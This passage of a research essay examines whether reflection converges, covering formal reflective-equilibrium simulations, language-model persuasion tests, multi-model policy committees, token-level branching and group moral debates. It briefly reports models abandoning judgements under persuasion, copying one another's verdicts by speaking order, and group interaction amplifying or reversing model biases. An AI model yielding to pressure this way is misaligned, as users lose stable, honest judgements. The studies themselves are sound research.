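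The study has one chain per scenario for each model, so it can measure movement within a run but not spread between runs. A model might move from duties to consequences to virtues in the same way every time, with no spread between runs. Or it might keep one framework throughout each run but use a different one in the next.

A follow-up test comes closer to measuring whether the endpoints were stable. Huang and colleagues tried to talk the two open-weight models out of their judgements in 40 chains, using three kinds of persuasion on each. The models changed or modified their judgement in 88% of attempts on chains with frequent switches, compared with 68% on chains that had kept to one framework. This would make sense if frequent switching indicated that a chain was near a boundary between two conclusions. However, the significance test (p = 0.015) appears to treat the 120 attempts as independent,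 although they came from only 40 chains, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

### Reasoning length and repeated answers

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring how spread changes with length. They asked models open-ended safety questions, such as ones about being disconnected, 30 times each, and measured how far the embeddings of the answers lay from their average. Answers were generally more spread out for questions that prompted longer reasoning. But this compares different questions, and harder or vaguer ones could cause both longer reasoning and more varied answers.

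Hägele and colleagues partly address this problem using GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They calculated the share of a model's error that came from variation between its answers rather than from a consistent mistake. When they split the answers to each question by length of reasoning, that share was substantially higher in the longer half, even though accuracy was similar. But they didn't set the length of reasoning in this comparison, and a model may reason longer on runs that are already going badly. When they assigned larger reasoning budgets, the share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Assigned budgets are better evidence of what extra reflection does, so these results don't show that reflection makes runs diverge.

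Graham and colleagues object to the measure. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores as maximally incoherent, because all its error is variation, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. This matters a great deal for Hägele and colleagues' claims about larger models. When Graham and colleagues reanalysed those models with other measures, they found them less variable than small ones. The flaw probably doesn't explain the result for longer reasoning, because it raises scores when accuracy is high, and accuracy was lower on questions with long reasoning. It also doesn't affect the embeddings of the open-ended answers.

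Two studies outside ethics tested whether reasoning removes the effect of a changed prompt. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured models' susceptibility to manipulations that produce cognitive biases, and found no reliable decline as the models used more reasoning tokens (up to about 3,400 in one model). *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared three wordings of the same probability questions, and found that answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. These findings count against rapid correction, with *a* well below 1. They don't rule out slower correction, especially if the manipulation remained in the prompt and continued to influence the reasoning.

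Researchers already have the techniques to measure the whole curve. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes how to cut off a copy of a model's reasoning after each step and make the model answer immediately, which shows what it would have concluded at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) restart the reasoning from a chosen point many times and record where the continuations lead, which could show when a run becomes committed to one attractor. For the charity question, 20 exact reruns and 20 perturbed runs, each cut at ten different steps, would require 400 forced answers, or 4,000 if each answer were sampled ten times. Madur's 3,000 calls cost about $30. Longer reasoning would cost more, but the price is unlikely to be the obstacle.

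The researcher would have to divide the material into steps in the same way for every run, because Tennant and colleagues found that giving two considerations in separate messages could change a model's advice. She should also continue each run well past the point where the views seem to settle.

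## Computer models of reflective equilibrium run from varied starts

Philosophers have recently turned Rawls's method into computer programs. These models come closest so far to the full perturbation experiment because researchers can run them from thousands of different starts, although the reasoners in them are very simple. The two main results seem to conflict. In one model, reflection makes reasoners with different starting views more likely to agree, but in the other it often separates reasoners who started out the same.

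### Commitments, theories and three measures

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a moral topic as a short list of sentences and a fixed set of valid arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. A reasoner's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts or rejects, and she can leave others open. Her theory is a set of sentences she uses as principles, drawn from the same list. Her commitments may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but her theory must be consistent.

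Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, score her position. Account is how well the theory fits her commitments. Systematicity is how much the theory settles with how few principles. Faithfulness is how far she has kept the commitments she began with. If the list has n sentences, not counting negations, then

account = 1 − (a/n)²

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)²

faithfulness = 1 − (f/n)².

Here a is a weighted count of mismatches between the agent's commitments and her theory. It rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory settles but she has left open. The theory has p principles and settles q sentences, including the principles themselves. The number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed is f, and adding new ones carries no penalty. Her total score is a weighted average of the three measures.

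She first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest total. She then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest total. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one of them at random.

In this model, every change raises the total and the number of positions is finite, so every run must come to rest. This rules out endless drift and chaos. The open questions are how many resting points there are and which starts lead to each.

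### One adjustment by hand

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives an example that uses only four sentences, three verdicts and a possible principle. Suppose a woman starts with the three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five. The principle is that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies her verdicts on framing and pushing but contradicts her verdict on diverting. The model weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

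In the first step she chooses a theory. The principle contradicts one of her commitments and settles one sentence she had left open (the principle itself), so a = 1.3 and account is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. Her commitments haven't changed yet, so faithfulness is 1 for every theory she could choose.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principle against killing | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
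| All three verdicts, as separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Only "you may divert the trolley" | 0.669 | 1 | 0.818 |

The three verdicts fit her commitments better, but she chooses the principle as her theory because it is simpler. In the second step she keeps that theory and reconsiders her commitments.

| Commitments | Account | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three original verdicts | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
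| The principle and all three verdicts | 0.938 | 1 | 0.966 |
| The principle, but no view on diverting | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| The principle, and a verdict against diverting | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She gives up her view that the bystander may divert the trolley. No further change would improve the total, so the run stops. Once she has adopted the principle, reversing her view on diverting scores higher than keeping it only because account has more weight than faithfulness.

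If she starts without her verdict about the judge, the same arithmetic makes "you must not push the man" the best theory in the first step, with a total of 0.966, compared with 0.912 for the principle against killing. In the second step she drops her verdict on diverting, and the run stops with that one prohibition and no opinion about anything else. The new endpoint scores 0.994, exactly the same as the old one.

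This happens because the systematicity measure gives the maximum score to any theory with a single principle, even one that implies nothing beyond itself. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) describes this as a shortcoming of the model. With the squared form of the measures above, only about 1% of the highest-scoring positions in the paper's simulations consisted of a single isolated sentence.

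Ties can also affect where a run ends. Beisbart and colleagues construct a start with five verdicts that lies exactly between two incompatible principles. A random choice decides which principle the reasoner ends up with, so even exact reruns split into two groups. Reversing one of the five verdicts breaks the tie, and the run ends with the principle that the new verdict supports.

### Freivogel's varied starts

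Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments among seven sentences and ran the model on each set from two random starts. The sentences had no content, so the runs test the method in general rather than on a particular moral topic. He counted only full equilibria, where the total score is as high as it can be from that start and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies. About half of the 26,000 starts (13,621) led to at least one.

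His program followed every branch at each tie, so it found all the endpoints that exact reruns of each start could reach. Of the starts that led to a full equilibrium, 77% led to only one, so their noise floor was zero. Different starts agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each start led to exactly one full equilibrium, and both reached the same one in 27% of those pairs. The figure would probably be higher for starts that differed by a single commitment, because many of the random pairs differed on most of the seven sentences.

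Freivogel then used weaker standards of agreement. One was compatibility, meaning that a reasoner could hold both positions without contradiction. Of the paired starts, 7% were compatible, compared with 31% of the paired endpoints. Among pairs that began incompatible, 27% became compatible, and among those that began compatible, 17% became incompatible. Another standard was similarity, measured with a version of Hamming distance, which rose only slightly on average. Starts that were more alike tended to lead to endpoints that were more alike, so the model doesn't generally magnify small differences.

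The rise from 7% to 31% overstates how much the runs converged. Random starts often contradict themselves, which makes them incompatible with everything, whereas a full equilibrium is always consistent. In a later sample of random starts for models of similar size, Freivogel and Cacean found that about 55% were consistent. If the same rate held here, both starts were consistent in only about 30% of pairs, and the 7% that were compatible made up almost a quarter of those. On this rough estimate, more than half of the increase came from each reasoner removing contradictions from her own views.

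A second set of simulations addressed the complaint that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starts for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different ones. In the example he shows in detail, at least three quarters of the successful starts could reach one of the 11 endpoints reachable from the most starts.

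Twenty-two endpoints can still differ greatly. In all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted at one endpoint and rejected at another. Exact reruns from a single start could produce this much variety in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist method, which can justify several different views but far from all of them. He thinks agreement comes mostly from systematicity, since few theories settle many questions with few principles. Additional simulations support this, because giving systematicity more weight made compatible endpoints more common. He also suggests that people whose endpoints disagreed on some sentences would have a reason to keep reflecting. That may be true, but the model can't test it because its reasoners never learn what anyone else thinks.

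### Other versions of the model

Freivogel and Cacean examined how much the results depend on the model's details. They replaced the squared measures with linear ones (1 − x instead of 1 − x²). They also tried reasoners who could change only one sentence at a time, instead of comparing every possible theory or set of commitments. Combining the two changes gave four versions, including the original. They ran these on up to nine sentences and 36 combinations of weights, for a total of 576,000 simulations.

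All four versions usually ended with consistent commitments, especially when account had more weight than faithfulness. Most other results varied. Freivogel and Cacean found that reasoners who changed one sentence at a time were more likely to get stuck at a position that wasn't the best available, and this became more common as the list of sentences grew. Full equilibria were fairly rare, though some weights produced many more of them. Freivogel had chosen his weights in the earlier study to produce more full equilibria, so those results describe the model under favourable conditions.

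Every version of the model still seems to lack a unique answer. The appendix *Trivial Endpoints* lists between 700,000 and 721,000 highest-scoring positions for each version, or about five per simulation on average. A minority of starts with many tied positions could account for most of them, and a single run may not be able to reach them all.

Freivogel and Cacean didn't compare endpoints from different starts, so their report doesn't show whether the rise in agreement would persist too. But one of their proofs suggests a limit on agreement. In the linear versions, if faithfulness has more weight than account, the reasoner keeps every commitment she started with. If two such reasoners begin with opposite verdicts on diverting the trolley, this kind of reflection won't bring them to agree on it. They might come to agree if account has more weight than faithfulness.

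### Cases with five features

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which reasoners consider cases one at a time. Each case is a list of answers to five yes-or-no questions, so there are 32 possible cases. If the reasoners are working out when the woman must help someone, the questions might be whether the harm is serious, whether the person is nearby, whether the sacrifice is small, whether nobody else can help, and whether her help is sure to work, and all five answers would be yes for the child in the pond.

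A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. If the pond is the central case and the tolerance is 0.2, she must help in the pond case and in the five cases that differ from it in one feature. With a tolerance of 0.4, she must help in 16 of the 32 cases. Leaving out the trivial principles that cover every case or none, there are 32 possible central cases and four tolerances, so there are 128 possible equilibria.

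Some cases come with an intuition to accept or reject them, meaning here that she must or need not help. The reasoner sorts cases without an intuition according to her principle. When an intuition and the principle conflict, she does one of four things:

- She moves the central case as little as possible, so that the principle agrees with the intuition.
- She changes the tolerance.
- She drops the intuition and follows the principle.
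- She postpones the case, and drops the intuition if the conflict is still there later.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter don't let a reasoner reverse a case she has already decided. If she can't change the principle without reversing one, she has to postpone the new case and give up her intuition about it. This rule guarantees that every reasoner finishes, because she considers no case more than twice.

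It can also make the order of the cases decisive. Suppose the woman starts with the pond and a tolerance of 0.4, and resolves conflicts by changing the tolerance. Only two cases come with intuitions. One is a costly rescue from a burning building that might fail, which she feels she need not attempt. The other is an appeal for famine victims who are far away and whom other people could help, and she feels she must give. Each case differs from the pond in two respects.

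If the burning building comes first, she narrows the tolerance to 0.2 to exclude it. To include the famine appeal she would have to widen the tolerance, which would bring back the building, so she gives up her intuition about the famine and ends with a duty to help in six cases. If the famine comes first, it falls under her principle and she accepts it. She then can't exclude the burning building without also excluding the famine, so she gives up her intuition about the building and ends with a duty to help in 16 cases. She could have kept both intuitions by making a distant emergency her central case, but someone who changes only the tolerance would never find that principle.

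### Ten reasoners with everything in common

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with groups of ten reasoners who never communicated, and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. Groups that started with different principles averaged close to ten, meaning almost no agreement. Every one of these groups reached more equilibria than any group that shared a starting principle.

Reasoners who shared a starting principle could still reach different equilibria. A group reached more equilibria when more cases came with intuitions, because each intuition could create a conflict that reasoners might resolve differently. Reasoners who mainly changed their tolerance stayed closer together than those who mainly moved the central case, since there are fewer ways to change a tolerance. Those who picked a strategy at random usually converged least.

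Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested whether more orderly intuitions would lead to fewer equilibria. They tied the intuitions to a single feature, so that reasoners never had an intuition to accept a case without the feature or to reject a case with it. This reduced the number of equilibria when few cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference when more than about a tenth of them did.

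Groups came close to full agreement only when their members shared almost everything: the starting principle, the mix of strategies, the ranking of features by importance, the number of intuitions and the order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people would rarely have this much in common. They also conclude that sharing a principle, intuitions and order of cases doesn't guarantee reaching the same endpoint.

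Ten reasoners who share all of these are exact reruns of one another, so their disagreement comes from chance and is the model's noise floor. In most of the simulations, even a reasoner with a preferred strategy used another one up to 10% of the time, and someone moving her central case often had several equally small moves to choose from. One such choice can greatly change which cases a principle covers. If the pond is the central case, the tolerance is 0.2 and the woman wants to include the famine appeal, she can move the centre to a pond far away or to a pond with other rescuers present. The two resulting principles cover six cases each but have only two in common. A group that always changed its tolerance, with everything else shared, should make no random choices and reach a single equilibrium.

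### Why the results point in different directions

The two studies began from opposite ends of the scale. Most of Freivogel's pairs were incompatible at the start, so reflection had far more room to raise agreement than to lower it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's most successful groups started with the same principle, so reflection could only preserve their agreement or reduce it. Reflection that brings distant views closer and scatters identical ones would produce both results. (The rule with noise and *a* = 0.8 in the previous section does exactly this.)

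The two studies also measured agreement differently. Freivogel found more agreement when he measured compatibility, but his figure for identical endpoints was only 27%. Baumgaertner and Lassiter mainly counted distinct equilibria, which treats two principles that differ on a few cases as no closer than two that differ on most of them. When they checked whether the differing final principles were at least close, they found that most lacked substantial overlap, even among reasoners with the same starting principle and order of cases. They defined substantial overlap as having the same tolerance and central cases that differed in no more than two features.

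The ban on revisiting decided cases is probably the most important difference. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, the reasoner considers all her commitments at every step and can reverse any of them, so cases have no order that could influence her. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, each decision limits all the later ones, as with the burning building. Their reasoners also lack the preference for principles that settle more cases, and Freivogel attributed the agreement he found to that preference.

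Baumgaertner and Lassiter defend their simplifications by arguing that they make equilibrium easier to reach, so real people should do no better. But the ban on revisiting decided cases makes it easier for each reasoner to finish, and may make it harder for different reasoners to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter accept that there may be a trade-off between finishing and agreeing, which weakens the inference to real people. A researcher could test this directly by letting reasoners reopen a few decided cases and seeing whether the number of equilibria fell. Some runs might then never end, but the researcher could set a limit and report how many runs reached it.

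### From simulated reasoners to people

Together the models are fairly strong evidence that following the method's rules perfectly from the same start can lead to more than one answer. Defenders who expect a single answer would have to add rules, such as a way of breaking ties. The models are much weaker evidence about how much real people would disagree, because the amount of disagreement depends on settings that nobody has measured in people, such as how much they value simple principles, how firmly they hold on to their first verdicts and how often they reconsider a decision.

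Real sets of moral views are also much larger. Freivogel and Cacean note that a reconstruction of one famous article on the trolley problem needed 25 sentences, which would give the reasoner about 850 billion possible sets of commitments to compare at a single step. People can't compare that many. They presumably change a few views at a time, and the simulated reasoners that worked this way often got stuck. Freivogel expects realistic reflection to have more possible endpoints than his model, because it would involve more ties and no agreed way to score a theory.

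Unlike the simulated agents in both models, people talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would produce agreement faster and more reliably, and compare it to the way courts follow earlier rulings. But people could also reach the same agreement by copying each other, so a researcher would need to know what each person thought before the conversation.

It is easier to find out whether people reopen decided cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants judged diverting the trolley more harshly if they had already judged a case of pushing or dropping a man. A follow-up could show people both cases again, remind them of their answers and invite them to change either one. If the answers of people who saw the cases in different orders then converged, the order effect would have come from treating the first answer as settled. If their answers still differed, being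 able to revise wouldn't be enough to remove the effect.

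## Language-model committees rerun from reworded starts

Computer models of reflective equilibrium simulate reasoners who each adjust a handful of sentences alone. Language models can argue about a case with each other in ordinary prose and change their positions over many rounds, and a researcher can restart the discussion from the same text. In *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) reran discussions among committees of language models that debate public policy. They found that rewording a scenario can change a committee's decision. They also report that runs move apart at an exponential rate, which would be a sign of chaos, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

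### Twenty versions of one scenario

Shimao and colleagues used 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. A committee of five language-model agents debates each scenario, which has three options, for 20 rounds. On each turn, an agent receives the scenario, the last 15 arguments and a table of every agent's latest preferences. It then writes an argument of at most 110 words and divides its preference among the options, for example 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The committee decides after the last round.

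In the main experiment, all five agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They ran on one graphics processor with every source of randomness switched off, and exact reruns were identical throughout. Shimao and colleagues then ran each scenario in 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes. They checked by hand that every version kept the same meaning. Nothing else differed between runs, so any difference in the results must have come from the wording or layout.

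To measure spread, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and took the Euclidean distance between these averages for every pair of runs. D(t) is the mean of those distances in round t. They then fitted a straight line to its logarithm over rounds 3 to 20,

ln D(t) ≈ c + λt,

and used the slope λ as their index of instability. They call it an empirical Lyapunov exponent.

A second measure, fragility, is the share of the 20 versions that did not lead to the most common decision. A fragility of 0.60, for example, means that only eight of the 20 versions did. With three options, the highest possible fragility is 0.65.

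Fragility is the more convincing of the two measures because it doesn't depend on how the runs separated. A committee that recommends one health system or another depending on the layout of its briefing is unstable, whatever the shape of the curve. But the discussion may not be the cause, since the new wording could have changed the agents' opinions before they read any arguments. Shimao and colleagues also ran a one-shot baseline, which is the right kind of comparison for testing this. If rewording changes one-shot answers as often as it changes committee decisions, the discussion hasn't magnified the effect of the rewording.

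The agents also reread the scenario on every turn, so a changed phrase can push them in the same direction 100 times (five agents for 20 rounds). A researcher could prevent this by restoring the original wording after the first round. Any further separation between runs would then come from the discussion alone.

### Commercial models at temperature zero

Shimao and colleagues also tested committees of commercial models, but with exact reruns instead of reworded starts. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. When they sent one prompt to GPT-4.1-mini 20 times, the answers still varied in about 40–50% of trials, although many users expect identical answers at that setting. They attribute this to tiny rounding differences in the provider's hardware. Because these were exact reruns, the indices below describe how the noise floor grew. They come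 from one of the health scenarios, with 19 or 20 runs of each committee.

| Committee | Index | Doubling time | Growth implied between rounds 3 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Five models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5 times |
| Five models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

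The single model was GPT-4.1-mini, and the mixed committee added a larger OpenAI model and models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. When agents had roles, one chaired the discussion and the others had mandates for welfare, rights, equity and security. The most stable committee's doubling time is longer than the discussion.

Assigning roles made the uniform committee less stable but the mixed one more stable, so the effects of the two kinds of diversity don't simply add together. The chair seems to matter most. When Shimao and colleagues removed the chair's mandate to draw the different views together, the index fell in all five scenarios, though the drop was statistically clear in only two.

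Shorter memory also lowered the index. Agents normally saw the last 15 arguments, or three full rounds. Limiting them to three arguments reduced the index in all four scenarios tested, and limiting them to one reduced it in both scenarios tested. Some divergence remained, perhaps because the agents still had the table of preferences. Shimao and colleagues conclude that committees magnify small differences by feeding earlier arguments back into the discussion. That is plausible, but shorter memory would also give a small difference less time to influence later rounds, even if nothing magnified it.

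### Does a positive index mean exponential growth?

If the spread in a committee grows exponentially, as it would at first under chaos, the index is positive. But a positive index doesn't prove that growth is exponential, because any curve that rises over rounds 3 to 20 also gives a positive slope.

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how much this matters. Under undirected drift, spread grows with the square root of the round number, so

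ln D(t) = c + ½ ln t.

The best straight line through this curve over rounds 3 to 20 has a slope of 0.051. It explains 94% of the variation in ln D(t), so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the mistake. Two other simple processes give the remaining values in the range that Shimao and colleagues observed.

| What happens in each round | Index over rounds 3–20 |
|---|---|
| Discussion removes 8% of every difference, but new accidents occur | 0.022 |
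| Accidents accumulate, and discussion neither shrinks nor magnifies them | 0.051 |
| Each run keeps moving at a steady pace in its own direction | 0.102 |

The first row is the most surprising because reflection brings runs together even though the spread of exact reruns rises at first. It shows the one-number model from earlier, with *a* = 0.92. The uniform committee without roles had an index of 0.0221, but its members could still have been correcting one another throughout.

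The two indices near 0.05 are what undirected drift would produce. The mixed committee's 0.0947 is too high for drift but slightly below the value for runs that move steadily apart. Runs might move apart this way if each committee settled early on a favourite option and grew more confident in it every round. The growth could still have been exponential, but the index can't distinguish exponential growth from several more ordinary possibilities.

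The shape of the curve distinguishes drift from exponential growth better than its average slope does. Under drift, spread would grow by a factor of 1.9 between rounds 3 and 11 but only 1.3 between rounds 12 and 20. Under exponential growth with the same index, it would grow by a factor of 1.5 in each half. Varying the size of the initial difference, as forecasters do, would be an even better test.

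Shimao and colleagues also varied the amount of randomness. For one immigration scenario, the index was 0.0838 at temperature zero and 0.0822 at a temperature of 0.7, and they argue from this that the instability comes from the committee's design. But more noise would leave the slope unchanged under drift too. Doubling the size of every random change doubles the spread in every round, which raises the logarithmic curve by the same amount throughout.

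They say that they use "chaotic" in an empirical sense, and that readers should treat the number as an "annealed instability index". "Annealed" means that they average the distances before taking the logarithm, whereas a true Lyapunov exponent tracks the logarithm of the distance between individual runs that start very close together. They don't claim that every committee is chaotic. With those qualifications, the index is a reasonable way to compare committee designs, and the differences between designs may well be real, but the paper's title is harder to justify.

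The experiment with the small open-weight model had no random accidents, so its results need a slightly different interpretation. Arbitrary differences between runs can still accumulate. Once two runs contain different sentences, each agent responds to different text, and the effects on its preferences may be as unsystematic as coin tosses. Square-root growth is therefore possible even in a fully deterministic committee, and the fragility result would hold whether or not it occurs.

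### From one token to a different decision

A deterministic committee can change course only if one of its agents writes a different word. A language model scores every possible next token and, with randomness off, picks the highest-scoring one. If the top two scores are almost equal, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, and every later agent then reads the changed text.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, used a committee of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which spent 20 rounds choosing between three designs for universal health coverage. The researchers replayed a discussion, stopped at a chosen token and altered the model's internal state at that one step. The alterations ranged from a thousandth of the size of that state to its full size. A trial counted as a branch if any of the next ten tokens changed.

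Trials branched in 604 of 5,120 cases where the top two tokens had been close, and in none of the 2,560 where the top token had been clearly ahead. The contrast held in five other policy scenarios (542 of 3,640 against 3 of 1,820) and in a smaller model. It also held when the researchers looked only at words and numbers, so it can't be explained by the stable positions being mostly punctuation.

The overall branching rate of 12% is less informative than the contrast between small and large alterations. The overall rate includes 640 unaltered control trials, which could not branch, and 334 of the 604 branches came from alterations as large as the internal state. When alterations were at most a tenth of that size, 142 of 3,200 trials branched, or about 4%.

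Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then followed 15 branches to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all 15, but the committee's decision changed in only three. Counting decisions misses some changes, since the agents' numerical preferences differed at least slightly in more than half of the branches, but a changed transcript is still a poor proxy for a changed conclusion.

Three out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers chose which branches to follow. They changed internal states rather than wording, and they warn that these changes don't imitate anything that would occur in normal use. They also didn't test a single agent for comparison, so the study can't show that committees magnify a changed word more than one model would alone.

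Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied a single model instead. They gave the same prompt many times to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model that reasons in writing before it answers. Each time, they added a tiny random change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The model itself ran without randomness, so these changes were the only difference between runs.

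In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated until the distance between them levelled off. Jaca and colleagues see these sudden jumps as evidence of strong sensitivity to the starting point, which is a mark of chaos. They acknowledge that the distance did not grow smoothly, that exponential curves fit it poorly and that they could not obtain a robust value for the Lyapunov exponent. As an alternative, they count the tokens until the first difference, which requires no assumption about how the distance grows.

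They also varied how far back the model could look. With a window of one token, the runs never separated, because the altered prompt could not affect later text. With slightly larger windows, the runs separated almost at once. At intermediate sizes they never separated, because the model produced enough identical text to fill the window before any token differed, and the altered prompt then fell outside it. With large windows the runs separated again, but later. Lengthening the memory therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower stability, and the reductions that Shimao and colleagues found at one and three arguments might not extend to every length in between.

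Jumps of this kind could also explain a positive index in a committee. If 10% of the pairs of runs that are still together jumped to a fixed distance apart in each round, the average distance would rise smoothly even though no pair separated gradually. The index over rounds 3 to 20 would be 0.059, close to the values for committees with roles. Plotting each pair separately, instead of the average, would show whether the pairs jump or separate gradually.

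Jaca and colleagues measured distances between internal states and between sentences, not between final answers. Two chains of reasoning can share almost no phrases and still reach the same decision, as the 12 unchanged decisions in the committee study illustrate.

### Groups of models on moral dilemmas

Choosing a health system involves guesses about costs and politics as well as moral judgement, so a committee could change its recommendation without changing its values. Two studies had groups of models discuss explicitly moral cases. Neither measured the spread between reruns, although both contain results that are easy to mistake for it.

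*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared how six models rated moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree on how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 7. Each copy then gave a final rating in private. In personal dilemmas, where someone must directly harm one person to help others, discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that diverts a danger.

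In one discussion, two agents considered a wartime case in which a doctor who performs fatal experiments tells a parent to hand over one of two children, or he will take both. The first agent rated handing over one child at 2, the second rated it at 3, and the next two ratings were 4 and 5. The ratings never fell from one turn to the next over 12 turns, and the discussion ended at 6. One agent then raised its rating to 7 in private. Each agent treated the other's increase as a reason to reconsider its own rating.

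All six models moved in the same direction, though GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. A shared shift like this can occur whether the spread of answers narrows, widens or stays the same. Suppose the woman deciding how much to give away consults a model three times, and it recommends 10, 15 and 20% of her income. If committees recommend 34, 35 and 36%, discussion has raised the average by 20 points and brought the runs closer together. Recommendations of 30, 35 and 40% would raise the average just as much but leave the spread unchanged, while 5, 35 and 65% would raise it by the same amount and make the spread six times as wide.

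Keshmirian and colleagues repeated each trial three times to make their averages more reliable. They didn't compare how much the repeated ratings varied when models worked alone with how much they varied when models worked in groups. Their data could support a rough comparison, although three runs are too few to show much about a single dilemma.

A shared shift still matters to anyone who wants to know where reflection would lead. If every run with two agents ends at 6 and every run with one agent ends at 3, each set of runs looks perfectly stable, but the endpoint depends on whether one agent or two took part, which nobody would offer as a moral reason. The size of the group could matter too. Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs and triads, but Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, report that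 interaction can strengthen individual models' biases, create new ones or reverse a model's preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to group size. Researchers should therefore vary group size separately from the wording.

### Agreement within a debate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was at fault in 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum they also used in their later study of rewritten dilemmas. They picked the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and gave verdicts again, for up to four rounds.

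Debate usually produced agreement. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66% of posts and came to agree on another 25%. Claude changed its first verdict in 28% of these debates, compared with only 3% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six out of 1,000 debates against Gemini.

The models' reasons converged as well. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list up to five values behind each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy, and measured how much the lists overlapped. The overlap rose by 30–60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, and by 6–17% in those that never reached consensus. Some of this may be imitation, since a model that adopts its opponent's verdict can also copy the justification.

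These figures describe agents within a single debate, and don't show whether separate debates about the same post would agree. In the other format, the models answered in turn, so the second had read the first's verdict before giving its own, and the order made a large difference. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude went first and GPT-4.1 second, compared with about 40% when the order was reversed. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict when both models answered at once, but it mostly agreed with Claude's verdict when it went second.

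When all three models took turns, almost every debate reached consensus, but the verdict depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude third, over 70% of the posts ended with a verdict in the narrator's favour. That effect disappeared when Claude went second. The distance between agents fell nearly to zero in both orders, so a researcher who looked only within the debates would have concluded that discussion had settled the matter, even though the verdicts still differed between orders.

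Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, to save money, so they could not measure how much results vary between identical runs. A gap between 90% and 40% over 1,000 posts is far too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence about any single post. In the researchers' later study, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely varied between exact reruns, but the debates used the most contested posts, where reruns probably differ more often.

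The missing measurement would not be hard to make. A researcher could take 100 of these posts and run 20 debates on each from the original text and 20 more from reworded versions, keeping the order of speakers fixed. That makes 4,000 debates, as many as in four of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiments combined. The researcher would record the verdict and the values after every round, and examine each pair of debates before averaging across them.

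## Where long conversations between language models settle

The committees in the previous section had to choose a policy or judge a dilemma. When researchers let two language models talk for longer, with little or nothing to decide, the conversations often settle into a recognisable pattern. These patterns look like attractors, but some have nothing to do with moral views.

Suppose two copies of a model discuss how much the woman should give to charity, and a researcher reruns the conversation ten times. By the end the copies always thank each other warmly and write in short, solemn sentences, but the amounts they recommend range from 5% to 50% of her income. These runs have settled into a style, and they would have settled on a stance if every run had recommended 20%. To show that the stance was a reasoned moral view, the researcher would also need to find that the copies give similar reasons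 in each run and apply them to new cases in similar ways. The copies should also lower the amount when told that she has lost her job, and keep it the same when her two arguments swap places.

### Copies of Claude left to talk

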